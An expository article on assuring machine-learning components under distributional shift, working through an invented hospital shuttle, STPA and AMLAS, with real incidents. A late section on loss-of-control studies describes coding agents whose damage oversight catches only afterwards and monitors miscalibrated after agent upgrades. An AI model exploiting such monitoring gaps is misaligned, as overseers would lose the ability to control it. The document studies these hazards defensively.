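# Assuring machine learning under distributional shift: the learned component and the system around it

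## What assurance, distributional shift and a system hazard are

Some machines that can hurt people now use machine learning, including cars, industrial robots and diagnostic software in hospitals. Such a machine contains at least one learned component, a part whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of writing as rules. The component usually has a narrow job, such as finding pedestrians in a camera image. The system is everything that produces the outcome: the learned component, the other hardware and software, the people and the procedures. Assurance is justified confidence that a stated claim is true, in this case that the system is safe. One difficulty peculiar to machine learning is distributional shift, a difference between the conditions in which engineers test a learned component and those in which operators use it.

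The running example is an invented shuttle that carries passengers round a two-kilometre loop in the grounds of a hospital at no more than 18 km/h, or 5 metres a second. A learned pedestrian detector takes in camera images and reports whether somebody is in the shuttle's path or about to step into it. When it reports somebody, conventional software applies the brakes. A human supervisor on board can also brake. On an ordinary day the shuttle has 200 encounters, which are occasions when somebody is actually in the path or about to step into it. To keep the arithmetic simple, the error rates below are far higher than any operator should accept.

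### Why a test score can stop being true

To build the detector, engineers collect examples, each pairing an input x (an image) with the correct output y (person or no person). A learning algorithm then adjusts the detector's internal numbers until its outputs match the correct ones as closely as possible on average. These examples take the place of a written specification, as the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes of learned components in general. The engineers then run the detector on examples held back from training. The test score is the share it gets wrong.

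Suppose the shuttle's test set holds 10,000 encounters, 9,500 in daylight and 500 at dusk. The detector misses 95 people in daylight (1%) and 50 at dusk (10%), for a total of 145, or 1.45%. The usual formula for sampling error gives a 95% margin of about ±0.23 percentage points. That margin is valid only if future encounters come from the same probability distribution as the test cases, which is an assumption of the formula and not something it tests.

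In winter, 40% of encounters happen at dusk. The detector's miss rates in daylight and at dusk have not changed, but its expected overall miss rate is now 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 10% = 4.6%. That is about nine missed people a day, instead of the three predicted from the test score. A summer test set ten times as large would not have helped, because it would only have given a more precise estimate of the summer miss rate.

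Distributional shift also happens in medicine. The National Academies explain that learning algorithms reach a low average error partly by tolerating more mistakes on rare cases. An imaging system trained at a university hospital can therefore do worse among military veterans or rural patients, for whom those cases are more common. According to their report, shift can also occur when training data include few examples from some of the conditions the system is intended for, or come from simulations that differ from the real world.

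### Three kinds of shift

Write P(x, y) for the joint distribution of inputs and correct outputs, that is, how often each input turns up together with each correct answer. Distributional shift then means

P_train(x, y) ≠ P_use(x, y),

where "train" covers the test data too. A joint distribution splits into factors in two ways, as P(x) × P(y|x) or as P(y) × P(x|y), and the common kinds of shift differ in which factor moves.

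In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, while the relationship between inputs and correct answers, P(y|x), stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then applied to cartoons of them. The correct labels are unchanged, but the classifier was never trained on images of this kind. The shuttle's winter is a milder case, since the test set did include dusk images and they have only become more common.

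A label shift changes how common each label is, P(y), but not what the cases with that label look like, P(x|y). The survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) notes that a pandemic can cause this shift in diagnosis. Suppose 80% of people with a disease have a cough and 10% of people without it do. If 2% of patients have the disease, a patient with a cough has a 14% chance of having it. If 20% have the disease, that chance is 67%. P(y|x) therefore changes too, but only because prevalence has changed, so a clinic that knows the new prevalence can correct for it.

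Concept shift is a change in P(y|x). No such correction repairs it, because the relation between input and answer has changed. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the everyday example of names for soft drinks, which vary by region across the United States even though the drink is the same. In a more consequential example from medicine, clinicians replaced the Sepsis-2 definition of sepsis with Sepsis-3, moving from markers of inflammation to markers of organ dysfunction. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) describes how this altered which patients carry the label. A patient with the same blood results could therefore have a different correct label after the change.

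In pure concept shift, P(x) does not change, so a monitor that compares today's images with the training images detects no change, however well it works. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes the extreme case, a yes-or-no task in which every probability flips to its opposite, so that a component that was always right becomes always wrong on the same inputs.

| Kind | What changes | On the shuttle's loop | Do the images look different? |
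|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of inputs | In winter more encounters happen at dusk | Yes, taken together |
| Label shift | How common each answer is | On an open day five times as many people cross | Yes, in that more of them contain people |
| Concept shift | The right answer for a given input | The hospital gives walkers priority, and people who used to wait at the kerb now step out | Not necessarily |

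On the open day, the detector still misses 1.45% of encounters, so its score is unchanged. But with 1,000 encounters, it now misses between 14 and 15 people a day, and the danger to the public is five times what it was.

Real changes seldom fit just one row. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives the upward drift of applicants' incomes as wages rise as an example of covariate shift. But if a given salary is now less informative about whether a borrower will repay, P(y|x) has changed too. The scheme also has a gap where an input in use never occurred in training. P_train(y|x) is undefined for that input, and *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the existing measure of concept shift fails for this reason. The three kinds are better treated as questions about a deployment (have the inputs changed, has the prevalence,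 has the meaning?) than as exclusive categories.

The definitions are more settled than the question of which kind of shift does the most damage. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) cites a study by Liu and others that found concept shift to be the main contributor to lost performance across a wide range of real shifts. That finding may not apply to a shuttle's cameras, because what counts as a person rarely changes. It is still awkward, because covariate shift is probably the kind researchers have studied most, according to the textbook. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that no method can withstand arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and answers, because the data the component learned from doesn't reflect those changes.

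All of this concerns natural shift, not adversarial attacks, in which someone crafts an input to make the component fail.

### From a statistical nuisance to a safety problem

Statisticians and machine learning researchers were the first to work on distributional shift, which they treated as a problem of accuracy. The term "dataset shift" goes back to Joaquin Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents a set of small test environments for safety research, cites their 2009 work on the problem.

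*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) lists distributional shift among five problems that could cause accidents. The other four are negative side effects, reward hacking (satisfying the letter of an objective but not its purpose), oversight that takes too many resources to exercise often, and unsafe exploration during learning. Amodei and colleagues worried more about silent failure under shift than about low accuracy. A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings does badly on noisy ones and is often highly confident in its errors, as some of them had seen themselves. A medical classifier with the same fault could give a wrong diagnosis so confidently that nobody sends the case to a doctor.

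"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes distributional shift as a model learning from a distribution p0 and then being used on a possibly different one, p*. The first requirement is that the model often perform well on p*. The second, which makes this a safety problem rather than a purely statistical one, is that the model detect when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or ask a person.

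Amodei and colleagues also describe a standard remedy. If only the inputs have changed, engineers can weight each test case by p*(x)/p0(x), the ratio of how common its input is in use to how common it was in the test. For the shuttle in winter, a dusk case gets a weight of 0.40/0.05 = 8 and a daylight case 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63. The 50 dusk misses then count as 400 and the 95 daylight misses as 60, which gives 460 in 10,000 and recovers the true 4.6%. With hardly any dusk cases in the test set, the weights would be huge and the estimate nearly worthless. A more serious problem is that the method assumes P(y|x) has stayed the same. Amodei and colleagues call this assumption very strong and untestable, since operators have little or no labelled data from use. That is right before the shuttle carries its first passenger, but "untestable" is slightly too strong afterwards, when the operator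 can pay people to label some recordings.

### Hazard, risk and the operational domain

Safety engineers start from harm and work backwards. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions in its surroundings. For example, it is a hazard if the shuttle is moving towards a person and nobody is braking. Whether harm follows depends on whether the person steps back. A missed detection is one possible cause of a hazard, not a hazard itself, and other causes involve no missed detection. Engineers use methods such as STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) to look for both kinds of cause. Risk combines the likelihood and severity of harm, so it depends on the shuttle's speed and the number of people nearby as well as on the detector.

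A safety claim also needs limits. The operational domain is the stated set of conditions in which the system is meant to work. In driving, it is usually called the operational design domain. The invented shuttle's domain is the mapped loop at up to 18 km/h, in daylight or at dusk, in dry weather or light rain, without fog, snow or ice. Real operational domains are similar. The licence Nevada issued in 2017 for a driverless shuttle in Las Vegas allowed urban streets, night driving and rain, but excluded complex urban environments, highways, residential areas, fog, snow and ice.

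Shift can occur even when a system stays inside its domain. The hospital shuttle never left its domain in winter, but its miss rate tripled. The National Academies add that many domains are open worlds, in which new kinds of vehicle or object appear even under permitted conditions.

Engineers combine these pieces in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment.

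### Reliability is not safety

A component is reliable if it meets its specification. No one can guarantee that a vehicle will never cause harm, so a system is considered safe if the remaining risk is acceptable. People confuse reliability with safety because broken parts do cause accidents.

A vehicle can do what it was programmed to do and still be in a collision, as happened to an autonomous shuttle in Las Vegas. *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle*, a 2019 brief from the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, describes the crash. On 8 November 2017, its first day of carrying passengers, the shuttle turned into a street where a delivery truck was backing into an alley. The shuttle's sensors detected the truck at 45 metres and tracked it continuously. The shuttle began to slow at 30 metres and stopped about 3 metres away, as programmed.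 The truck kept reversing, and its front tyre hit the shuttle eleven seconds after the shuttle had stopped.

The shuttle's detection and braking both worked. The truck driver had seen the shuttle and assumed it would stop a reasonable distance away. The attendant on board could sound the horn only with a hand-held controller, which was in a storage space at one end of the cabin, so he and the passengers waved instead. The NTSB named the driver's manoeuvre and his expectation that the shuttle would stop as the probable cause, and the attendant's not being in a position to take manual control as a contributing factor. The operator then required attendants to keep the controller to hand. Nobody was hurt. One accident cannot show how common such collisions are, but it shows that they can happen in clear weather on a permitted street, even when detection and braking work.

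Nancy Leveson, whose work underlies much of modern system safety, writes in *Engineering a Safer World* that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. *Is There a Direct Correlation Between Reliability & Safety?* quotes her and accepts that a reliable operation can be unsafe, but maintains, based on a reliability engineer's thirty years of experience, that reliability and safety go together more often than not. They can both be right, because a correlation across many plants is a good reason to buy reliable parts but weak grounds for certifying a particular machine.

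The distinction between component reliability and system safety is older than machine learning. When American engineers developed the Atlas and Titan missiles in the 1950s, each was responsible for the reliability of his own part, and nobody was specifically responsible for the safety of the whole system, according to NASA's *introduction to system safety* (2013). In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that AI developers are repeating the mistake with benchmark scores such as AUC (area under the curve), which measure properties of a component. They consider good scores necessary but not sufficient, because safety emerges from how the parts interact. Their definition of an AI system includes cultural beliefs and political and economic forces. That may reflect how disasters happen, but an assessor has to limit what to examine, and the definition does not help set that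 limit.

### Two claims about the shuttle

The first claim is that engineers must reduce the effects of shift in the component itself. This is open to doubt, because a winter miss rate of 4.6% would be only a nuisance if the supervisor caught every person the detector missed. The claim therefore depends on how reliable the supervisor and the other safeguards are, and on whether they tend to fail at the same moments as the detector. People also see less well at dusk, so the supervisor may miss the same people the detector does.

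The second claim is that a detector that handled every shift would still miss some hazards. Las Vegas already shows that not every harm traces back to a wrong output, so the open question is how much of the harm has other causes. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, think most of it does. They compare three of the five problems from 2016 with real cases, including the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The component appears to have failed, since the car's software did not identify her as a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. The official finding, as they report it, was an inadequate safety culture, in which managers could review how the car's operators behaved but rarely did. However, Raji and Dobbe chose their cases to illustrate a point, and distributional shift was not among their three problems. Both the component and the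 safety culture failed in Tempe, and either a better detector or a watchful operator might have saved the woman.

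## Analysing the hazards of the whole system first

System safety engineers begin with losses, which are the outcomes that somebody wants to prevent, and with the hazards that can lead to them. They then look for the parts, people and procedures that could cause those hazards. An analysis that starts with the ways the shuttle's pedestrian detector can be wrong may leave out every accident in which the detector is right. Starting with the whole system also helps engineers judge the detector, because they cannot say how many missed pedestrians are too many without knowing what happens after a miss.

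### Why working parts can make an unsafe system

Engineers usually cope with complexity by taking a system apart, studying the pieces and combining the results. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out the conditions under which this works. Each part must operate independently and behave the same alone as it does in the whole. There must be no feedback loops, and engineers must be able to study interactions two at a time. These conditions hold when calculating an aircraft's weight, but often not when assessing its safety.

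One example comes from the car ferries of Washington State. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off, as cars do on a ferry. One day the rental cars on board all disabled themselves, though nothing was wrong with the cars, the devices or the ferries, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived to drag them off.

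Software that works exactly as designed can still contribute to a fatal accident, as it did when a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in September 1993 on a wet runway in a crosswind. Thrust reversers slow an aircraft after touchdown but are dangerous in the air, so the software blocked them until it detected a load of 6.3 tons on each main landing-gear strut and wheels turning at 72 knots or more. The crosswind brought one side of the aircraft down first, and the wheels skimmed over the water. Thomas (2018) reports that the reversers did not deploy for nine seconds, by which time the aircraft was 1,525 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. Two people died and 51 were seriously injured. Airbus later lowered the load threshold to 2 tons.

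Leveson and Thomas call safety an emergent property because no part of a system has it alone. The specification at Warsaw was wrong, since 6.3 tons was the wrong number, but nobody could have found the mistake by checking the software against that specification. To find it, engineers had to consider the software together with crosswinds, wet runways and pilots who needed to stop.

The problem is harder for learned components because they often have no written specification. In *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, Smith, Denney and Pai (2020) classify the ways in which such a component can contribute to a hazard, including by producing accurate outputs. In one example, a lane-keeping system correctly locates lane markings that road workers have removed and correctly estimates its distance from them, so the car moves into the neighbouring lane. In another, an unmanned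 aircraft has learned to avoid collisions by banking left because doing so earned the highest reward in training. It then meets another aircraft head-on at short range, where the rules of the air require both to bank right. Smith, Denney and Pai name distributional shift as one possible cause of the second case.

### Safety as a control problem

Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* proposes STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which explains accidents by inadequate control instead of by chains of failures. A controller can be a person, a program or an organisation. It sends commands to a process, receives feedback about it, and chooses its commands using a process model, which is its picture of the process's state. An accident happens when nothing keeps the system within its safety constraints, which can result from a broken part or from a wrong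 process model.

The Mars Polar Lander is a simple case of a wrong process model. When the spacecraft extended its legs, its touchdown sensors produced false signals. Engineers expected this, but the software requirements did not include it. The software registered a landing and shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, stresses that STAMP extends the older view rather than replacing it, because engineers still have to control component failures.

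Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, apply this to AI. They treat harm from an AI system as emerging from interactions among technical parts, people and institutions, during development as well as use. They also point out that people disagree about what counts as harm from an AI system, whereas in aviation everyone agrees that a crash is a loss. Choosing which losses to consider is therefore partly a value judgement, which testing the model can't settle.

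### STPA on the hospital shuttle

STPA is the hazard analysis that Leveson and Thomas built on STAMP. It has four steps, which analysts repeat as the design develops.

Analysts first name the losses and work back from them to hazards. For the shuttle, one loss is that somebody suffers an injury. Another is that a patient gets treatment late, because the loop crosses the ambulance entrance. Three hazards can lead to these losses:

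- H1: the shuttle is moving towards a person and nobody is braking.
- H2: the shuttle is standing where it blocks ambulances.
- H3: the shuttle is braking so hard that standing passengers fall.

Inverting each hazard gives a constraint. H2 becomes the constraint that the shuttle must not stand in the ambulance entrance. A second constraint applies if it does, for example that somebody must move it within 30 seconds. Constraints can conflict. A more sensitive detector will miss fewer people, but the shuttle will also make more needless stops, some of them in the ambulance entrance.

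The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. An operations manager is at the top of the shuttle's diagram, and sets the timetable and can suspend the service. The onboard supervisor comes next, followed by the braking software and then the vehicle. Commands run down the diagram and feedback runs up. The detector is part of the feedback because it supplies information but issues no commands. Other learned components are harder to place. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon analysed a sepsis alert that nominally advises physicians. If the hospital makes its use compulsory, the alert in effect controls the physicians.

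Analysts then check each command in the diagram for four kinds of unsafe control action, which Thomas (2013) lays out as the columns of a table. Here they are for one command, the braking software's "apply the brakes".

| Kind | Example on the shuttle | Was the detector right? |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The software does not brake for a person at dusk | No, it missed the person |
| Given when unsafe | It brakes at full force for somebody far ahead, and a standing passenger falls | Yes |
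| Wrong time or order | It brakes half a second late for somebody who has just stepped out | Yes |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | It releases the brakes at a stop because the path ahead is clear, while a passenger is still getting off | Yes |

The examples are there to illustrate the four kinds, so the proportion of "yes" in the last column has no significance. In the late braking example, the shuttle can hit somebody even though the detector is right in every image. Suppose that the detector processes ten images a second and the software waits until five in a row show a person, so as not to brake for a shadow. At 5 m/s, the shuttle travels 2.5 metres during that half second. At a deceleration of 2.5 m/s², it then needs another v²/2a = 5²/(2 × 2.5) = 5 metres to stop. If it braked immediately, it would stop short of somebody who steps out 6 metres ahead, but the wait leaves only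 3.5 metres for braking, so it hits the person at √(5² − 2 × 2.5 × 3.5), or about 2.7 m/s (10 km/h).

Finally, analysts look for causal scenarios, the ways each unsafe control action could come about. Perhaps engineers added the five-image rule after passengers complained of needless stops, and did not tell the colleagues who had calculated the stopping distance. Perhaps the supervisor saw the person in time but expected the software to brake, because nothing in the cabin shows what the detector has found. Analysts also consider commands that come on time but have too little effect, as when the shuttle brakes on wet leaves. These scenarios lead to requirements. For example, the software could be required to brake gently from the first image, and the cabin to have a display showing what the detector has found.

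### Starting from the parts instead

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), by contrast, starts from individual parts. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) describes its steps. Engineers list what a part is supposed to do and how it can fail. They score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number. On the shuttle, missing a pedestrian at dusk might score 9 × 5 × 7 = 315, and mistaking a shadow for a person 3 × 6 × 2 = 36. The engineers would therefore work on the missed pedestrian first.

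STPA does not produce such a ranking. But the half-second delay has no obvious place in an FMEA, because the software is working correctly when it waits for five images. A good analyst might still find the delay, since engineers can apply FMEA to a process as well as a part, but following the procedure does not lead the analyst to it.

It is uncertain how much more STPA finds in practice. Leveson and Thomas, who developed the method, write that in many comparisons with FMEA's close relatives and other traditional methods, analysts using STPA found every scenario the others did and many more, at a much lower cost. Their handbook refers readers to workshop presentations for the details. Eight years later, Leveson wrote that scientific comparisons with the traditional tools were only beginning. Smith, Denney and Pai intend their categories to be used alongside FMEA, which seems sensible for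 the shuttle too, since its cameras and brakes can still fail.

### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark over much of the city. Waymo had hundreds of driverless taxis based there. Residents filmed some of them stopped at or in the middle of junctions, and the company suspended its service from that evening until Sunday afternoon, Fortune reported.

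Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days after the power cut, explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally ask a person to confirm the choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut. The requests came in a spike and formed a backlog, and in some cases the delayed answers added to the congestion. Dark signals are rare on a normal day, so this was a distributional shift, and by Waymo's account the cars themselves largely coped with it. The company does not say how often a car got stuck, so outsiders cannot calculate a success rate.

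Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University and an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, saw no sign of a software failure in the cars. He called the incident an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not help so many cars at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble started. He also asked what would have happened in an earthquake.

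An invented fleet shows how such a backlog can form. On a normal day its cars send 6 requests a minute, and the staff can clear 40. In a power cut 60 arrive every minute, so the queue grows by 20 a minute. After 30 minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and the newest will wait 600/40 = 15 minutes for an answer. In general, if λ requests arrive and staff clear μ of them each minute, a request that arrives after t minutes waits (λ − μ)t/μ minutes. The calculation assumes a fleet so large that requests keep coming at the same rate while 600 cars stand still. No car's error rate has changed, and engineers who tested one car on its own would have seen it get a prompt answer every time. The example also supports Koopman's point about timing. If the manager takes the cars off the road after 5 minutes and no more requests arrive, the queue peaks at 100 and the longest wait is two and a half minutes.

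The requests in this model are interchangeable, but in San Francisco some robotaxis were blocking others, as Bryant Walker Smith noted from pictures in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. Staff may then have to free certain cars first, which is difficult if the company's system treats each car as independent. Smith speculated that poor management of the queue, a loss of wireless communication, or cars not accepting the advice they received might explain the jams. In its account, Waymo confirmed that there was a backlog but did not say how staff decided which car to help first.

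In STPA's terms, the confirmation was a control action that came too late, which is a separate problem from staff giving a wrong answer. The corresponding constraint is that a car must not stand in traffic waiting for an answer that staff cannot give in time. An operator could meet it by hiring more staff, having waiting cars pull over or limiting the number of cars in service. One of Waymo's remedies is to give its cars more information about power cuts so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. This changes the cars' own software, so components matter here too. But if the cars request confirmation less often, staff also make fewer checks, and somebody has to decide whether that trade-off is safe.

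This analysis has the benefit of hindsight, but transport and fire officials had reported dozens of standstills before California approved the commercial service in August 2023, and Smith and Matt Wansley had already called for emergency planning that allowed for overwhelmed remote staff. Waymo says that its confirmation procedure dates from its early deployment and was effective in smaller outages, and that it is now adapting the procedure to its current scale. Leveson observes that most accidents follow a change in some assumption behind the design. She recommends that analysts write these assumptions down, in this case that staff can answer every request promptly, so that somebody can watch for changes.

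### Studies of STPA on learned systems and frontier AI

Studies of STPA on AI mostly report which hazards the analysts found. None of the following compares accident rates with and without the method.

In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) searched for papers that apply STPA to systems with learned components and narrowed 144 results to 31. Road vehicles were the most common subject. Only two of the 31 papers modelled the development of the system as well as its operation. This gap is serious because the shuttle's trouble in winter began when somebody assembled a test set with few dusk encounters, and a diagram of the shuttle on the road does not include that person. Qi and colleagues propose an extension, DeepSTPA, that adds control loops for data preparation and training and for the layers inside a neural network. Compared with an existing STPA of an automatic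 emergency braking system, their diagram covers more control actions, which gives analysts more places to look for unsafe ones. The comparison does not show that DeepSTPA avoids more hazards.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon analysed the development of three systems: a sepsis alert for premature babies, an algorithm that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. The lead author carried out each analysis. The sepsis analysis drew mainly on a published paper. The insulin analysis drew on monthly meetings with two researchers over eight months, and the image generator analysis drew on eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. The method's four steps still applied, with some reinterpretation. One common cause of hazards was missing feedback between the people who collect data and those who build models with it. Rismani and colleagues also found a cause that they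 consider specific to AI, in which retraining or an update changes what the system can do before anyone has adapted the safeguards.

It is unclear whether companies would use the method. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people who work on the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. Each heard a five-minute introduction to STPA and another to FMEA, and discussed each method for about ten minutes. They thought the methods could give their work a useful structure, but described product teams with an incentive to launch quickly and little time for analysis. These are first impressions from people without training in safety engineering.

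Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, tried to reduce the effort by using a large language model for much of the work. For an app that recommends hiking trails, they used the model to help list 20 groups with a stake in the app, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. Finding the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. One hazard was that the app might recommend a trail in dangerous conditions, which they doubt they would have thought of without the model. They designed controls for only three of the 50, and they acknowledge that developers still have to judge which hazards matter.

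Two recent studies concern people losing control of AI systems. In one of them, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) wrote prompts to help analysts find causes of such a loss. They demonstrated the prompts on an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. They used a simple control loop, which leaves out systems with several agents and systems that modify their own training.

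In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used public documents to model a generic AI company with coding agents that work on its own software. They applied STPA and two related methods. In one unsafe control action they identified, the oversight team stops an agent only after it has done damage, because the alarm reaches the team late or the company's decision procedure takes too long. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe reviewing their agents' work after a session has ended, so a warning can arrive when the code is already in use.

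Carlucci and colleagues found another hazard using the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which looks for ways ordinary variation in people's work can add up to an accident. When the company upgrades the agent, the monitor is still calibrated to the old one, so the company has itself caused a distributional shift for the monitor. The analysis does not show that any of this happens at a real company. Only somebody with access to operational data could confirm that.

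### Boundaries, judgement and missing probabilities

Analysts have to choose where a system ends. The shuttle's analysts could include the ambulance service, the camera manufacturer and the hospital's budget. Hong and colleagues found more than a thousand hazards for a hiking app, partly because they deliberately looked beyond the usual boundaries. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon draw the boundary around what somebody can control. In their example, a builder can put up a fence on the roof under repair but not on the neighbour's. By this rule, the shuttle's analysts would include where the shuttle stops but not how fast an ambulance drives. Losses can still occur outside the boundary, such as when a patient is treated late. The rule makes the analysis finite, but it can leave gaps between organisations. If a city's traffic department and a robotaxi company each analyse only what they control, neither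 may analyse a junction full of robotaxis when the traffic lights are out.

The results also depend on the analyst. Carlucci and colleagues accept that other people working from the same documents would probably have found different hazards, but reply that this is true of qualitative methods in general and that STPA lets others inspect the judgements. This helps reviewers challenge what is in the analysis more than it helps them find what is missing.

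A second team can help estimate how many scenarios have been missed. Suppose two teams analyse the shuttle separately and find 40 and 50 causal scenarios, with 30 in common, for a total of 60. The first team has found 30 of the second team's 50, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all scenarios, there are 40/0.6, or about 67, and neither team has found about seven of them. Teams with similar training tend to overlook the same things, so the true number is probably higher.

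STPA does not give probabilities either, but a manager who can afford only two of twenty safeguards needs some way to choose. Its supporters think probabilities would be misleading. Leveson and Thomas argue that software and people do not fail at random as worn parts do, so there is no basis for calculating their probability of failure. Even hardware figures can be badly wrong. The manufacturer of one type of aircraft battery had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. Instead of using probabilities, Leveson defines risk by how well the controls can enforce the safety constraints. Carlucci and colleagues decline to rank their hazards because estimates based only on public information would look more precise than they are.

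This is too strict for learned components. The shuttle's detector has been measured to miss 10% of people at dusk, and that figure remains a good estimate as long as dusk encounters stay much the same. Some of the papers that Qi and colleagues surveyed combine STPA with methods that can use such figures, including fault trees, which are diagrams of how separate failures lead to an accident. For the shuttle, STPA would supply the scenario in which the detector and the supervisor both miss somebody at dusk, and measurements would show how often to expect it. In winter, the detector misses 8 of the 80 dusk encounters a day on average. If the supervisor misses a fifth of those 8, nobody brakes in 1.6 encounters a day. A figure like that can be the basis for a numerical requirement. There may be no usable data for other scenarios, such as a manager suspending the service too late, and the operator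 has to control those without knowing how likely they are.

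## Setting requirements for the component and its data

One of the shuttle's hazards is that it moves towards a person while nobody brakes. Engineers cannot test a pedestrian detector against this hazard directly, because the hazard also depends on the supervisor. They have to decide how many misses to allow the detector, then turn that limit into a requirement they can measure on images and instructions for the people who collect them.

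### A budget for missed pedestrians

The budget starts with a decision about acceptable risk. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) lists the usual grounds for this decision: the performance of an existing system, existing safety standards, and the views of experts and users who know the setting. Suppose the hospital compares the shuttle with the minibus it replaced and decides that the detector and the supervisor may both fail to respond to a person in at most 0.01% of encounters. With 200 encounters a day, that allows an average of one such failure every 50 days.

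Suppose also that the supervisor fails to catch 5% of the detector's misses. If d is the detector's miss rate, then

d × 0.05 ≤ 0.0001, so d ≤ 0.002.

The detector is therefore allowed to miss at most 0.2% of people, but in testing it missed 1.45%, about seven times the limit. Without a supervisor, the limit would be 0.01%. Hawkins and colleagues accept that human oversight can justify a looser requirement on the component, but they want the looser requirement to account for automation bias, people's tendency to rely too heavily on a machine.

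The 0.2% depends on two assumptions about the supervisor. One is that the 5% holds under all conditions. If it rises to 20% at dusk, the detector may miss no more than 0.05% of people then.

The other assumption is that the 5% does not depend on why the detector missed somebody. Suppose the detector misses 80 people because of unusual clothing and 20 because a parked van half hides them. The supervisor fails to catch one of the 80 and four of the 20, which makes 5% overall. Engineers then retrain the detector so that clothing no longer confuses it. Its misses fall from 100 to 20, but the supervisor still fails to catch four of them, because the van blocks its view too. The supervisor's failure rate is now 20%, although the supervisor has not changed, and an engineer who still relied on the 5% would expect only one person to go uncaught. Separate tests are needed to establish whether real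 supervisors achieve 5%.

### From encounters to images

The budget is set per encounter, but the detector works on single images. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) explains why a requirement such as "detect a pedestrian in the road" is too vague. Engineers need to specify what counts as a pedestrian, the distance and degree of occlusion at which the detector must still work, and how many consecutive errors the system can tolerate.

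The shuttle's braking software waits for five positive images in a row, and the shuttle needs 7.5 metres in all to stop. If somebody steps out at exactly that distance, the detector has time for only one run of five. If it gets each image right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all five right with a probability of 0.99⁵, or 95.1%, and the shuttle brakes too late in the other 4.9% of such encounters. To keep that to 0.2%, the detector can be wrong in only 0.04% of images. In practice errors cluster, since somebody half hidden in one image is usually half hidden in the next. If the detector always got all five images right or all five wrong, an error rate of 0.2% per image would be enough. The right figure is somewhere in between, so it is safer to set the requirement on whole encounters and use the per-image figure as a guide during development.

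Burton writes a safety requirement as a contract:

for every input i, A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i)).

The output M(i) must satisfy the guarantee G whenever the assumptions A about the surroundings hold. Nobody can prove this for every possible image, so engineers instead require a minimum probability, which for the shuttle is P(G | A) ≥ 99.8%. That probability depends on how often each input occurs in the operational domain, which Burton thinks nobody can describe perfectly for a task as complex as automated driving.

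Engineers can make the requirement less sensitive to this by setting the 0.2% limit separately for daylight and for dusk. The overall rate is a weighted average of the two rates, so if both are within the limit, it is too, even in a winter with more dusk encounters. Separate limits protect against changes in the mix of listed conditions, but not against a new condition or a change within one, such as a broken street lamp that makes dusk darker.

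### Scoping and requirements in AMLAS

AMLAS, the method that Hawkins and colleagues developed at the University of York, organises this work into six stages: scoping, requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. Each stage produces documents and part of the safety argument, and engineers may have to return to an earlier stage after a bad result. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) goes through the stages for an illustrative stop-sign detector for a self-driving car.

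In the scoping stage, engineers give the component its share of the system's safety requirements, without yet using any machine learning terms. A car that misses a stop sign may drive into a junction at speed. One that sees a stop sign where there is none may brake in front of following traffic. The calculation starts from how many signs a careful and competent driver would miss per 1,000 miles, and takes account of how many signs the car passes, how many video frames show each one and how far the car needs to stop. Paterson and colleagues arrive at three requirements:

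- The detector finds a stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
- In each frame, the probability that it reports a stop sign that does not exist is below 1%.
- It places signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

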